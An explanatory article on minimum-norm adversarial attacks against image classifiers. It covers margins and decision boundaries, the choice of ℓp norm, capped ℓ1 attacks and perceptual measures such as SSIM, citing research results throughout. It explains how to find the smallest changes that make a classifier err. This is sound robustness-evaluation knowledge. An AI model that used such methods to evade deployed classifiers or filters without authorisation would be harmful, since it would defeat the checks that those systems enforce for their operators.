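# Minimal-perturbation adversarial attacks on images: how the smallest misleading change is defined, penalised and measured

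## The smallest change that alters a classifier's answer

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong, usually without changing how a person would judge it. In image classification, the alteration can be so slight that the original and altered images look identical. A minimal-perturbation attack, or minimum-norm attack, is a search for the smallest alteration that works. Researchers use the size of that alteration to measure robustness, with a larger one indicating a more robust model. In its taxonomy, the US standards agency NIST (2025) classes these as evasion attacks, which alter a trained model's inputs but not its training data.

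### Images, scores and boundaries

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A greyscale image of h by w pixels has hw values, one brightness value per pixel, and a colour image has 3hw. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 puts it between 0 and 1. A handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard test collection of 28 × 28 images, is a point in a space of 784 dimensions, and a colour photograph of 299 × 299 pixels is a point in a space of 268,203 dimensions.

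From these numbers the classifier computes one score per class. The scores are its logits, Z₁(x), Z₂(x) and so on, and the class with the highest logit is its answer. (A last step, the softmax, converts logits into probabilities without changing their order.) For an image x whose correct class is y, the margin is the correct class's logit minus the highest of the others:

m(x) = Z_y(x) − max over j ≠ y of Z_j(x)

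The margin is positive when the classifier's answer is correct and negative when it is wrong. The points where the margin is zero form the decision boundary. For networks with smooth activation functions, *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) describes the boundary between two classes as a surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it. With many classes, the whole boundary is the union of such surfaces.

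An attack changes the image while holding the network's weights fixed, the reverse of training. It uses the gradient of the margin with respect to the image, which gives, for each pixel value, the rate at which the margin changes as that value changes. An attacker with full access to the model, called white-box access, can compute this gradient by backpropagation, the same procedure used to compute gradients in training.

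In a linear classifier with two classes, the gradient gives the direction of the shortest path to the decision boundary. The margin is m(x) = w·x + b, where w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Its gradient is w everywhere, so the boundary is flat and the shortest path to it runs along −w. The Euclidean length of that path is m(x)/‖w‖₂, which is the size of the smallest misleading change as long as the path stays within the permitted pixel values. Deep networks have curved boundaries, and no such formula exists for them.

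### The formal problem and its fixed-budget counterpart

Write δ for the perturbation, the difference between the altered image and the original. The attacker's problem is then:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to m(x + δ) < 0 and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every i

The symbol ‖δ‖ stands for a measure of size, usually one of the ℓp norms, which the next section compares. The margin condition requires the model to make a mistake, and the last condition, the box constraint, keeps the result a valid image. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, state the problem in this form and add that the answer is δ = 0 when the model already misclassifies x, so a model with 80% accuracy on unaltered images has a distance of zero on the other 20%. Under a strict inequality, no smallest δ exists, because a point just past the boundary can always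 move a little closer to it. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, count a point on the boundary itself as a changed answer. With that convention, and leaving the box constraint aside, the length of the smallest ℓ2 perturbation equals the distance from the image to the boundary.

This version of the attack is untargeted, since any wrong class will do. A targeted attack must make Z_t the highest logit for one chosen wrong class t. The untargeted minimum equals the smallest of the targeted minima. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, ran targeted attacks on an MNIST classifier for every wrong class. With the loss function they found most effective, the mean ℓ2 distance was 1.94 for the easiest target, 3.47 for a target picked at random and 6.03 for the hardest. A published distance is therefore hard to interpret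 without knowing how the target was chosen. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, call targeted attacks "error-specific" and untargeted ones "error-generic", and use "targeted" for attacks on particular samples or users.

A fixed-budget attack exchanges the objective and the constraint. The evaluator picks a size ε in advance, and the attack looks for trouble within it:

minimise m(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and the box constraint

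An attack succeeds if it pushes the margin below zero. The best-known example is the fast gradient sign method, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). It computes one gradient of the training loss and shifts every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises that loss. With ε = 0.25, it misled a simple softmax classifier on 99.9% of the MNIST test images. That result doesn't show how often a smaller ε, such as 0.1 or 0.05, would have succeeded.

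Solving the minimum-norm problem gives the smallest misleading perturbation of an image x. Let d*(x) be its size. A fixed-budget attack with budget ε has a solution if d*(x) ≤ ε and none if d*(x) > ε. Robust accuracy at ε is therefore the share of images with d*(x) > ε, so one number per image is enough to calculate it for every budget. For example, if five images have distances 0, 0.4, 0.9, 1.3 and 2.1, robust accuracy is 80% at a budget of zero, 60% at 0.5 and 40% at 1.0. Plotting it for all budgets gives the robustness–perturbation curve. A fixed-budget attack can recover the same curve only if it is run again at each budget of interest.

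### From spam filters to photographs

The search for the smallest change that evades a classifier predates its use on images. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, studied spammers who want to get past a filter while changing their message as little as possible. They defined a classifier's "minimal adversarial cost" as the lowest cost of any message it lets through, where cost is a weighted sum of the changes to the spammer's ideal message. Their attacker could not look inside the filter and had to learn by submitting messages. They proved that, against linear filters with continuous features, a manageable number of submissions is enough to come as close to the minimum as the attacker likes. Nelson, Rubinstein and Huang (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, extended the theory to any classifier that splits the feature space into two regions, at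 least one of them convex, and to costs measured by ℓp norms.

In 2013 two groups independently turned to gradients. The first came from computer security. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which dates from 2013 but was posted later, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) rejected attacks that only just cross the boundary, because a defender could defeat them by slightly moving the decision threshold. They chose the fixed-budget form, in which the attacker pushes the classifier's score as far into the wrong class as a distance limit allows. As an illustration, they altered a handwritten "3" so that a linear classifier labelled it a "7", with the total change capped at 5,000 grey levels, or about 19.6 on the 0-to-1 scale. Their main trial used malicious PDF files, which an attacker can extend but not easily cut. Adding 5 to 10 keywords was enough to get past a linear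 detector almost every time.

According to Biggio and Roli, the second group wanted to interpret what deep networks had learned and had no attacker in mind. They looked for the smallest changes that would flip a network's answer, expecting the background or the structure of the object to change, but the changes turned out to be almost invisible. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) posed the minimum-norm problem directly, in targeted form, with the ℓ2 norm and the box constraint. They solved it approximately, using a penalty formula discussed in a later section, and gave adversarial examples their name.

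Szegedy and colleagues reported the size of a change as the root-mean-square change per pixel value, √(Σ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)²/n), where x is the original image, x′ the altered image and n the number of values. This is the ℓ2 norm of the change divided by √n, which makes images of different sizes comparable. For AlexNet, a leading photograph classifier of the time, the average over 64 examples was 0.006508, a typical change of less than two levels on the 0-to-255 scale of an image file. The altered photographs printed in the paper were chosen at random and show various subjects, but AlexNet labelled them all as ostriches.

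The experiments on MNIST put optimised changes next to random ones. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole range from black to white, made the digits hardly readable, yet accuracy was still 51%. Optimised changes of about 0.06 brought it to 0%, on digits that remained perfectly legible. The paper also gives figures for six separate models:

| Model | Test error, unaltered digits | Average optimised change that leaves 0% accuracy | Error under noise of 0.1 | Error under noise of 0.3 |
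|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak weight decay | 7.4% | 0.062 | 5.0% | 15.6% |
| Linear, medium weight decay | 9.4% | 0.10 | 10.1% | 11.3% |
| Linear, very strong weight decay | 20% | 0.14 | 18.3% | 22.7% |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 | 0% | 5% |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 | 0% | 4.3% |
| Autoencoder features | 1.9% | 0.086 | 0.8% | 3.1% |

Weight decay is a training penalty on large weights. The last three columns refer to training images. The network with layers of 100 units made no mistakes under noise of 0.1, while optimised changes little more than half that size misled it every time. Among the linear classifiers, the one that needed the largest change, 0.14, was by far the least accurate on unaltered images, so a large distance alone does not indicate a good model.

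Geometry explains most of the gap between noise and optimised changes. Near a flat boundary, only the part of a perturbation perpendicular to the boundary moves an image towards it. A random perturbation in d dimensions has only about 1/√d of its length in any given direction, so random noise must be about √d times as long as the best perturbation to cross the boundary. Fawzi and colleagues prove this for linear classifiers and extend it to curved boundaries whose curvature is small enough. For MNIST, √d is 28, which is the same order of magnitude as the experiment's result that noise had to be about sixteen times as strong as the optimised changes to mislead the classifier on half of the images. Goodfellow and colleagues instead calculate the effect of an optimised change. If each of n pixel values moves by ε in the direction its weight favours, a linear score shifts by ε times n times the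 average size of a weight. This shift grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than ε.

Theorists are still studying this finding. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) extends it to most convolutional networks, the type that long dominated image recognition.

### What the smallest distance is good for

d*(x) is attractive mainly because it needs no budget. Any ε is somewhat arbitrary, and Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers* that the curves of two models can cross, so the choice of ε can decide which model looks more robust. Measuring a distance for each image avoids that choice and also shows which images lie close to the boundary. *DeepFool* (2015), which introduced an early fast attack, defines an adversarial perturbation as the smallest one that changes the classifier's answer,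 and bases its definition of robustness on it.

Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. They argue that minimal changes show how sensitive a model is, but that a security assessment should assume an attacker who uses the whole budget to make the mistake as confident as possible. This is persuasive where the attacker has only an approximate copy of the model, or where the defender may shift the decision threshold, since an example that barely crosses one boundary may not cross a slightly different one. It matters much less when counting the mistakes of a known, fixed model, because confident and narrow mistakes count the same. Both men later co-wrote a paper with Pintor and colleagues in which they preferred minimum-norm attacks for evaluating robustness, because one run gives the accuracy at any budget.

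The distance also does not measure the direction of a change. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) concludes that direction matters as much as magnitude. It shows an altered horse that is still clearly a horse, although its perturbation, at a length of 1.2, is longer than that of a comparison image.

A more serious limitation is that nobody observes d*(x) directly. An attack finds a perturbation that works, but a smaller one may exist, so its size is only an upper bound on d*(x). Robust accuracy computed from such distances may therefore be too high but not too low. Loose bounds made defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, look far more effective than it was. It had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then attacked the distilled networks with better-designed searches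 and succeeded on 100% of images, finding small misleading changes that the earlier attacks had missed. A lower bound requires a mathematical proof about the network, which is much harder to obtain.

### Why the search is hard

The first difficulty is the constraint that the classifier must err. It either errs or it doesn't, and a slight change to a pixel value usually leaves that answer the same, so the slope is zero almost everywhere and a gradient method has nothing to follow. Attacks replace the answer with a continuous quantity such as the margin, but even that can be nearly flat. Biggio and colleagues found that plain gradient descent could not get started on many PDF files when the detector was a neural network, which at first made the networks seem much more robust than they were. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* similarly reports that in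 networks trained far beyond their best test performance, many gradients at points away from the boundary came out as exactly zero.

The second difficulty is that a deep network's margin is not a convex function of the image, so the region of misclassified images can bulge towards the original in several places. A search that follows the gradient reaches one bulge and moves to the point on it nearest the original, where every small step either lengthens the perturbation or restores the correct answer. It stops there, even though another bulge may be closer. Szegedy and colleagues noted that their method would be exact for a convex loss but was only approximate for neural networks.

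## Choosing a norm for the size of the change

Turning one pixel from black to white and brightening every pixel by an invisible amount can both mislead a classifier. Which change is smaller depends on how size is defined, so a minimum-norm attack requires a definition first. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of 102 attack implementations, lists four norms as typical: ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, in order from sparse to increasingly dense changes.

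### Four measures of size

For a perturbation δ with n values, the four norms are:

- ‖δ‖₀ = the number of values that differ from zero
- ‖δ‖₁ = |δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δₙ|
- ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)
- ‖δ‖∞ = the largest of |δ₁|, …, |δₙ|

The general formula is ‖δ‖ₚ = (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p). Setting p to 1 or 2 gives ℓ1 or ℓ2, and ℓ∞ is the limit as p grows. ℓ0, which counts the changed values, is not a true norm, because doubling every change would double a true norm but does not affect the count.

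The table below compares three changes to a 32 × 32 colour image, which has 3,072 values.

| Change | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One value, by 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 values, by 0.1 each | 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| All 3,072 values, by 0.01 each | 3,072 | 30.7 | 0.55 | 0.01 |

The single large change is the smallest of the three under ℓ0 and ℓ1, and the faint change to everything is the smallest under ℓ2 and ℓ∞. ℓ0 counts only how many values change, so an attack can move each altered value all the way to 0 or 1. ℓ∞ measures only the largest change, so an attack can move every value up to the limit. ℓ2 squares each change, so one change of 0.2 counts as much as four of 0.1, which favours spreading the change over many values. ℓ1 adds up the sizes of the changes, so one change of 0.2 counts as much as two of 0.1. Spreading a change therefore doesn't reduce its ℓ1 norm, and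 an attack puts its changes wherever the classifier is most sensitive, which is often in a few places. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that none of the four norms perfectly measures what people notice.

### Counting pixels or counting values

A pixel in a colour image has three values, for red, green and blue, and authors disagree on how ℓ0 should count them. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel as changed if any of the three differs. They don't consider a distance meaningful if it lets an attacker change one colour plane but not another, though they relaxed this rule to compare fairly with earlier attacks that counted differently. Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, also count pixels. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, let every value change independently. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 × 32 colour images in ten classes, their attack therefore chooses among 3,072 values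 rather than 1,024 pixels.

Altering k pixels alters between k and 3k values, so for any image the smallest possible value count is between one and three times the smallest possible pixel count. An ℓ0 result of 30 could mean thirty pixels or as few as ten, depending on whether pixels or values are counted. The two rules can also lead an attack to different perturbations of the same image, because once it has changed a pixel's red value, changing the green and blue values adds nothing to a pixel count but adds two to a value count.

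### The smallest change for a linear classifier

The linear classifier of the previous section, with margin m(x) = w·x + b, shows exactly how the norm shapes the answer. A perturbation δ changes the margin by w·δ, so an image with a positive margin m reaches the boundary when w·δ = −m. Hölder's inequality limits how much a perturbation of a given size can achieve:

|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

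Leaving the box constraint aside, the smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary therefore has size m/‖w‖_q, the margin divided by the dual norm of the weights. The norm ‖·‖_q is the dual of ‖·‖_p, so ℓ2 is paired with itself and ℓ1 with ℓ∞.

*Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) gives the direction that lowers the margin most under each norm. Under ℓ∞, every value moves up or down by the same amount, whichever lowers the margin, so the total drop is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights. Under ℓ2, each value moves in proportion to its weight. Under ℓ1, the whole change goes to the value with the largest absolute weight, where each unit of change lowers the margin most.

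Take two values with weights (4, 3) and a margin of 1. Both weights are positive, so an attack has to subtract:

| Norm to minimise | Dual norm of (4, 3) | Amounts subtracted | ℓ1 size | ℓ2 size | ℓ∞ size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 4 | (0.25, 0) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| ℓ2 | 5 | (0.16, 0.12) | 0.28 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| ℓ∞ | 7 | (1/7, 1/7) | 0.286 | 0.202 | 0.143 |

All three perturbations lower the margin by exactly 1. For ℓ2, the reduction is 4 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.12 = 1. Each perturbation is the smallest under its own norm and larger than necessary under the other two. The sizes of the smallest changes differ modestly with two values, but the differences grow with the size of the image. If 3,072 weights all equal 1 and the margin is 1, the smallest change is 1 under ℓ1, about 0.018 under ℓ2 and about 0.0003 under ℓ∞.

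ℓ0 has no dual norm, and without the box constraint one value with a non-zero weight would always be enough. With it, each value can lower the margin by at most its weight's absolute value times the room it has left before reaching 0 or 1. For a linear classifier, the smallest count comes from taking the values with the largest such products until they add up to the margin. No comparable shortcut exists for deep networks. Cinà, Villani and colleagues point out that finding minimum-ℓ0 solutions is an NP-hard problem, meaning that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time.

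The box constraint also affects the smallest ℓ1 change. Suppose the first value in the example is only 0.1. It can fall by at most 0.1, which lowers the margin by 0.4, so the second value has to fall by 0.2 to remove the remaining 0.6. The smallest ℓ1 change is now 0.3, spread over both values. Croce and Hein work out the general case in *Mind the Box*. For an image with uniformly random values and an ℓ1 budget of ε, the best step changes more than 2ε values on average, over a reasonable range of budgets. A random value can move 0.5 on average before it reaches the edge of the box, so a budget of 12 is enough to move about 24 values to the edge. Any attack that uses the whole budget must change at least 12 values, because each value can move by at most 1.

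With several classes, each wrong class j has its own boundary. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, estimate the distance to it as

(Z_y(x) − Z_j(x)) / ‖∇Z_y(x) − ∇Z_j(x)‖_q

The estimated distance to the boundary between two classes is the gap between their logits divided by the dual norm of the difference between the logits' gradients. This estimate is exact for linear classifiers. For a network, it holds only as far as the gradients stay roughly constant, so the attack recomputes it at every step.

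The class with the second-highest logit does not always need the smallest change. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024) prove this for linear classifiers under ℓ2 in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*. The change needed to reach a class is its logit gap divided by a gradient term, so a class with a gap of 2 and a gradient term of 10 needs a change of 0.2, less than the 0.5 needed for a class with a gap of 1 and a gradient term of 2. On two photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, they misled a network by targeting the classes with the 18th- and 52nd-highest logits after a standard set of attacks had failed.

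Changing the norm can also change which class is nearest. Suppose two wrong classes each score 1 below the correct class, with gradient differences of (4, 3) and (5, 0). Under ℓ2, both are at a distance of 0.2. Under ℓ∞, the class with (4, 3) is nearer, at 1/7 against 1/5, but under ℓ1 it is farther, at 0.25 against 0.2.

### Why budgets do not convert

A fixed-budget result such as "60% robust accuracy at 0.5" means little until the reader knows the norm. For CIFAR-10, Scionis and colleagues use the standard reference budgets of 12 for ℓ1, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 8/255 for ℓ∞, which permit very different changes. A change of 8/255 in all 3,072 values of an image is within the ℓ∞ budget, but its ℓ2 size is 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74, which is three and a half times the ℓ2 budget. Its ℓ1 size is 8/255 × 3,072, or about 96, which is eight times the ℓ1 budget.

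The comparison reverses for concentrated changes, as the next table shows in levels on the 0-to-255 scale of an image file.

| CIFAR-10 budget | Change per value if spread evenly | Largest change to a single value |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 8 levels | 8 levels |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 2.3 levels | 127.5 levels |
| ℓ1, 12 | 1 level | 255 levels |

An attacker can turn four pixels from black to white within the ℓ1 budget, but not within either of the other two. None of the three sets of permitted changes contains another, so a model that withstands every attack within one budget may still be fooled by an attack within another.

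A perturbation's size in one norm does limit its size in the others. Its ℓ2 length is between its ℓ∞ size and √n times that size, and its ℓ1 size is between its ℓ2 length and √n times that length. If the smallest misleading ℓ2 change to a CIFAR-10 image is 0.5, the smallest ℓ∞ change is between 0.009 and 0.5, and the smallest ℓ1 change is between 0.5 and 27.7. Each range spans a factor of 55, so the smallest change in each norm still has to be measured separately.

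The factor grows with image size. Scionis and colleagues use ImageNet budgets of 40 for ℓ1, 3 for ℓ2 and 4/255 for ℓ∞. At the common input size of 224 × 224, changing every value by 4/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 6.1 and an ℓ1 size of about 2,360, which is 59 times the ℓ1 budget. Carlini and Wagner misled an ImageNet network, Inception v3, by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which moves no value by more than one level. On a 299 × 299 image, that change can have an ℓ2 length of up to 2.03.

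Budgets also vary within a norm. *S2O* (2026), a paper on adversarial training (training a model on adversarial examples to make it more robust), reports CIFAR-10 accuracy against all three norms at once, under two sets of budgets. The smaller set uses 12 for ℓ1, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 2/255 for ℓ∞, and the larger uses 12, 1.5 and 8/255. A change of 2/255 everywhere has an ℓ2 length of only 0.43, so the ℓ2 limit in the smaller set already covers everything that the ℓ∞ limit permits, and an ideal ℓ∞ attack would find nothing that an ideal ℓ2 attack missed. In the larger set, an ℓ∞ attack could find more, because a change of 8/255 everywhere has an ℓ2 length of 1.74, which exceeds the ℓ2 limit of 1.5.

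### Capping the largest change inside an ℓ1 budget

An ℓ1 budget limits the total change but not its distribution, and ℓ1 attacks tend to concentrate it. Whether they need to is the subject of an October 2026 study, *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* by Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat. They kept the ℓ1 budget B fixed and added a cap c on the change to any single value:

‖δ‖₁ ≤ B, ‖δ‖∞ ≤ c, and the box constraint

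With c = 1 the cap has no effect, because the box already stops any value from changing by more than 1. They then lowered c from 64/255 to 2/255, halving it each time.

The main experiment covered six standard models (trained without adversarial training), two each on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar images in 100 classes) and ImageNet. Shirian and colleagues ran three attacks on each model, giving 18 settings: APGD-ℓ1, which comes from *Mind the Box*; SLIDE, an older gradient attack; and the ℓ1 version of the fast minimum-norm attack by Pintor and colleagues. B was 4 for the CIFAR images and 20 for ImageNet. For each setting, they selected the tightest cap at which the attack kept at least 95% of its uncapped success rate.

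In all 18 settings the selected cap was 32/255 or less, with a median of 8/255. At these caps, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success, and the median peak change fell by 80%. The effective number of changed values, defined as ‖δ‖₁²/‖δ‖₂², nearly tripled. The small size of the caps is more informative than the 97%, since the selection rule guarantees at least 95%. On ImageNet, for example, APGD-ℓ1 misled a ResNet-50 network on 89.0% of images without a cap and on 85.0% when no value could move by more than 4/255.

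Shirian and colleagues checked whether the capped attacks looked less concentrated only because they made less change in total. They reran the uncapped attacks with each image's budget set to the ℓ1 size of its successful capped perturbation. For APGD-ℓ1 on a CIFAR-10 model, the median peak was 0.306 without the cap and 0.063 with it, for the same total change. The uncapped reruns still succeeded on 99.3% of these images, so nearly all of them had both concentrated and spread-out solutions.

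The retention figures are hard to interpret because the uncapped attacks missed some perturbations they could have found. Against a vision transformer on ImageNet, APGD-ℓ1 succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and on 78.8% with a cap of 32/255. Every perturbation allowed under a cap is also allowed without one, so a perfect search could never do better with a cap. The study's selected cap for this setting, 4/255, gave 67.3%, which is 106% of the uncapped result but only 85% of the best result. Retention can therefore understate how much a cap reduces success. SLIDE's figures are also harder to compare because its capped and uncapped versions enforce the ℓ1 budget differently. A stricter rule requiring 99% retention raises the median cap from 8/255 to 32/255.

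Adversarially trained models gave less uniform results. These are the tightest caps that kept 95% of the uncapped success:

| Test images | Norms used in adversarial training | APGD-ℓ1 | SLIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ1 | 32/255 | 64/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 64/255 | 64/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | No cap met the rule | 64/255 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ | No cap met the rule | 4/255 |

One plausible explanation for the APGD-ℓ1 results is that training against ℓ∞ changes teaches a model to withstand small shifts across the image but leaves it vulnerable to large individual changes. SLIDE's 4/255 on ImageNet does not fit this explanation well. The study does not establish the cause, but it shows that no single cap suits every model and attack.

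### Capping during the search

A simpler way to enforce a cap is to run an ordinary ℓ1 attack and then clip any change that exceeds the limit. Shirian and colleagues tried this on 4,750 CIFAR-10 images with a cap of 16/255. APGD-ℓ1 succeeded on 46.7% of the images after clipping, compared with 92.2% when it respected the cap throughout. The minimum-norm attack succeeded on 3.8% after clipping, compared with 91.9% when it respected the cap throughout.

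In the linear example with weights (4, 3) and margin 1, the smallest ℓ1 change subtracts 0.25 from the first value. Clipping this change to a cap of 0.15 discards the excess and lowers the margin by only 0.6, so the classifier is still right. A search that takes the cap into account can make up the difference by changing the second value too. It subtracts 0.15 from the first value and 0.133 from the second, which lowers the margin by 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 and is enough to mislead the classifier. The ℓ1 size of this change is 0.283, slightly more than the original 0.25.

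The minimum-norm attack is probably affected more because it is designed to stop just past the decision boundary, where almost any reduction in the change restores the correct answer. APGD-ℓ1 uses its budget to push further into the wrong class, so its images can lose some of the change and still be misclassified.

Shirian and colleagues keep the attack within its limits during the search by replacing each proposed perturbation with the nearest one that satisfies all of them. If clipping the proposal to the cap and the pixel range leaves it over the ℓ1 budget B, the procedure instead shrinks every proposed change by the same amount, stopping at zero, and then clips the result to the cap and the pixel range. It chooses the amount of shrinkage so that the final total is exactly B. The next gradient step starts from this perturbation and can lower the margin by changing values that have not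 reached the cap or the edge of the pixel range.

The same problem arises with the box constraint. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein show that earlier ℓ1 attacks first fitted the perturbation to the ℓ1 budget and then clipped the image to the 0-to-1 range. This left part of the budget unused and some permitted images out of reach. When Croce and Hein replaced the two steps with one exact projection, the attacks improved in almost every case they tested.

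### Practical grounds for the choice

The norm should suit the specific threat being modelled, if there is one. Zhong and Liu connect sparse changes with physical cases such as broken pixels on an LED screen and stickers on road signs, where a small part of the image changes a great deal and the rest stays the same. ℓ0 suits broken pixels. For stickers, which cover connected areas, they use a variant that counts groups of pixels. ℓ1 often replaces ℓ0 because it is easier to optimise, but they warn that a perturbation within an ℓ1 budget need not be sparse, and the results of the capped attacks support this. ℓ∞ or ℓ2 is the natural choice for a faint disturbance across the whole image.

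When an evaluator has no specific threat in mind, comparability with earlier results matters more. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) identifies CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 as the most commonly reported task on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models. Of the 30 robust models that Scionis and colleagues test, 22 were adversarially trained against ℓ∞ changes alone. An evaluator who chooses ℓ∞ will therefore have the most results to compare with. However, this budget may not be realistic. The 2021 paper objects that changes of this size are so strong that even simple detectors spot them almost perfectly. Scionis and colleagues add that a model robust to dense changes may be much weaker against sparse ones, which existing benchmarks do not cover. Reporting results for one dense norm and one sparse norm would help reveal this weakness.

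Some norms also have more solvers than others. For CIFAR-10, Cinà, Rony and colleagues ran 42 attack implementations for ℓ2, 33 for ℓ∞, 21 for ℓ1 and only 6 for ℓ0. Many are versions of the same few methods, so the counts overstate the variety. Of the seven minimum-norm solvers that Scionis and colleagues use, six handle ℓ2, four handle ℓ1, and three each handle ℓ0 and ℓ∞. Running a second, different solver can show whether a measured distance is a loose upper bound, and this check is easiest under ℓ2 because it has the most solvers to choose from.

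## Distances modelled on human vision

No ℓp norm accounts for human vision, but researchers who rely on one often assume that images close in that norm also look alike. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) divides this assumption into two claims and argues that both are false.

### Closeness and likeness

For a given distance limit ε, closeness is not necessary for likeness if some images that look alike are more than ε apart. An attack confined to ε then misses changes that nobody would notice. Closeness is not sufficient if some images within ε of each other look different. The attack can then produce an image that people also classify differently, and a model trained to keep its old answer on that image learns a wrong label.

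Two images can look alike even when the ℓp distance between them is large, as small movements show. Shifting a 32 × 32 greyscale image of alternating black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, by one pixel leaves it looking like the same stripes. But every value changes by 1, so the ℓ2 distance is 32, the largest possible for such an image. Real photographs are less extreme. Sharif and colleagues measured two 32 × 32 colour pictures that another group had slightly shifted and rotated, making a network misclassify a dog as a cat and a horse as a truck. In both, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values had changed, the ℓ2 distance was at least 15.83 and the ℓ∞ distance was at least 0.87. Both distances are roughly thirty times the standard CIFAR-10 budgets.

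Noise in a flat region can be easy to see at a much smaller distance. In *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2019) added random noise of up to 15 levels in either direction to a 20 × 20 patch of plain bright green. The noise is visible when added to the green channel but not when added to the blue channel. Both changes are the same size under every ℓp norm. Their ℓ2 distance is about 0.7, less than a twentieth of the distance for the rotated pictures.

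### What people see within a norm limit

Sharif and colleagues tested sufficiency on 399 people in the United States, who each chose one of ten labels for each of 25 small images. One group saw unaltered images, a second saw images altered to mislead a network, and a third saw images with changes of about the same size, designed to mislead people as well. The study used two networks, both among the most robust of their time.

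A member of the team edited each digit image by hand while watching the network's answer, trying to change as few pixels as possible. The edits changed 4.48% of the pixels on average, or about 35 of 784, compared with 4.90% for the automatic attack shown to the second group. For the photographs, a program searched for misleading perturbations at a fixed distance. The table gives the share of labels that people chose correctly.

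| Norm and size of change | Images | Unaltered | Altered to mislead the network | Altered to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, 4–5% of pixels | 75 MNIST digits | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| ℓ2, 6 | 100 CIFAR-10 photographs | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| ℓ∞, 0.1 | 100 CIFAR-10 photographs | 91% | 79% | 36% |

People rated their confidence in the hand-edited digits at 4.19 out of 5, nearly as high as the 4.47 for unaltered digits, so most of the edited images had become other digits. For the photographs, confidence fell to about 3, which suggests that people struggled to recognise anything.

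The photograph results are less relevant to current practice because the changes were large. An ℓ2 distance of 6 is twelve times the standard CIFAR-10 budget, and an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 is about three times the standard ℓ∞ budget. Sharif and colleagues accept that lower limits might make it impossible to mislead people, but note that the same limits might also rule out attacks that mislead only the network.

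On MNIST, ordinary attack distances can be as large as the distance between real digits from different classes. Ian Goodfellow's lecture *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) shows a real 7 and a real 9 that are only 3.21 apart in ℓ2. Carlini and Wagner reported a mean distance of 3.47 for attacks with a randomly chosen target. Beyond some point, a larger minimum distance is therefore no longer better, since a model that classified every image within 3.5 of that 7 as a 7 would misclassify the 9.

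### Structural similarity

The structural similarity index, SSIM, which Zhou Wang and colleagues introduced in 2004, compares two images one small window at a time. If the matching windows have means μ and μ′, variances σ² and σ′², and covariance s, their similarity is:

SSIM = (2μμ′ + C₁)(2s + C₂) / [(μ² + μ′² + C₁)(σ² + σ′² + C₂)]

The terms with means compare brightness, and those with variances and covariance compare contrast and pattern. For pixel values from 0 to 1, the constants are usually C₁ = 0.01² and C₂ = 0.03², which keep the formula stable in dark or flat windows. The image's score is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1.

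SSIM penalises noise much more in flat areas than in textured ones. Suppose an attack adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.03, about eight levels, without changing the mean. In a flat window, σ² and s are zero and σ′² is 0.0009, so the score is 0.0009/0.0018, or 0.5. In a textured window with a standard deviation of 0.2, the same noise, with the same ℓ2 size, gives a score of about 0.99.

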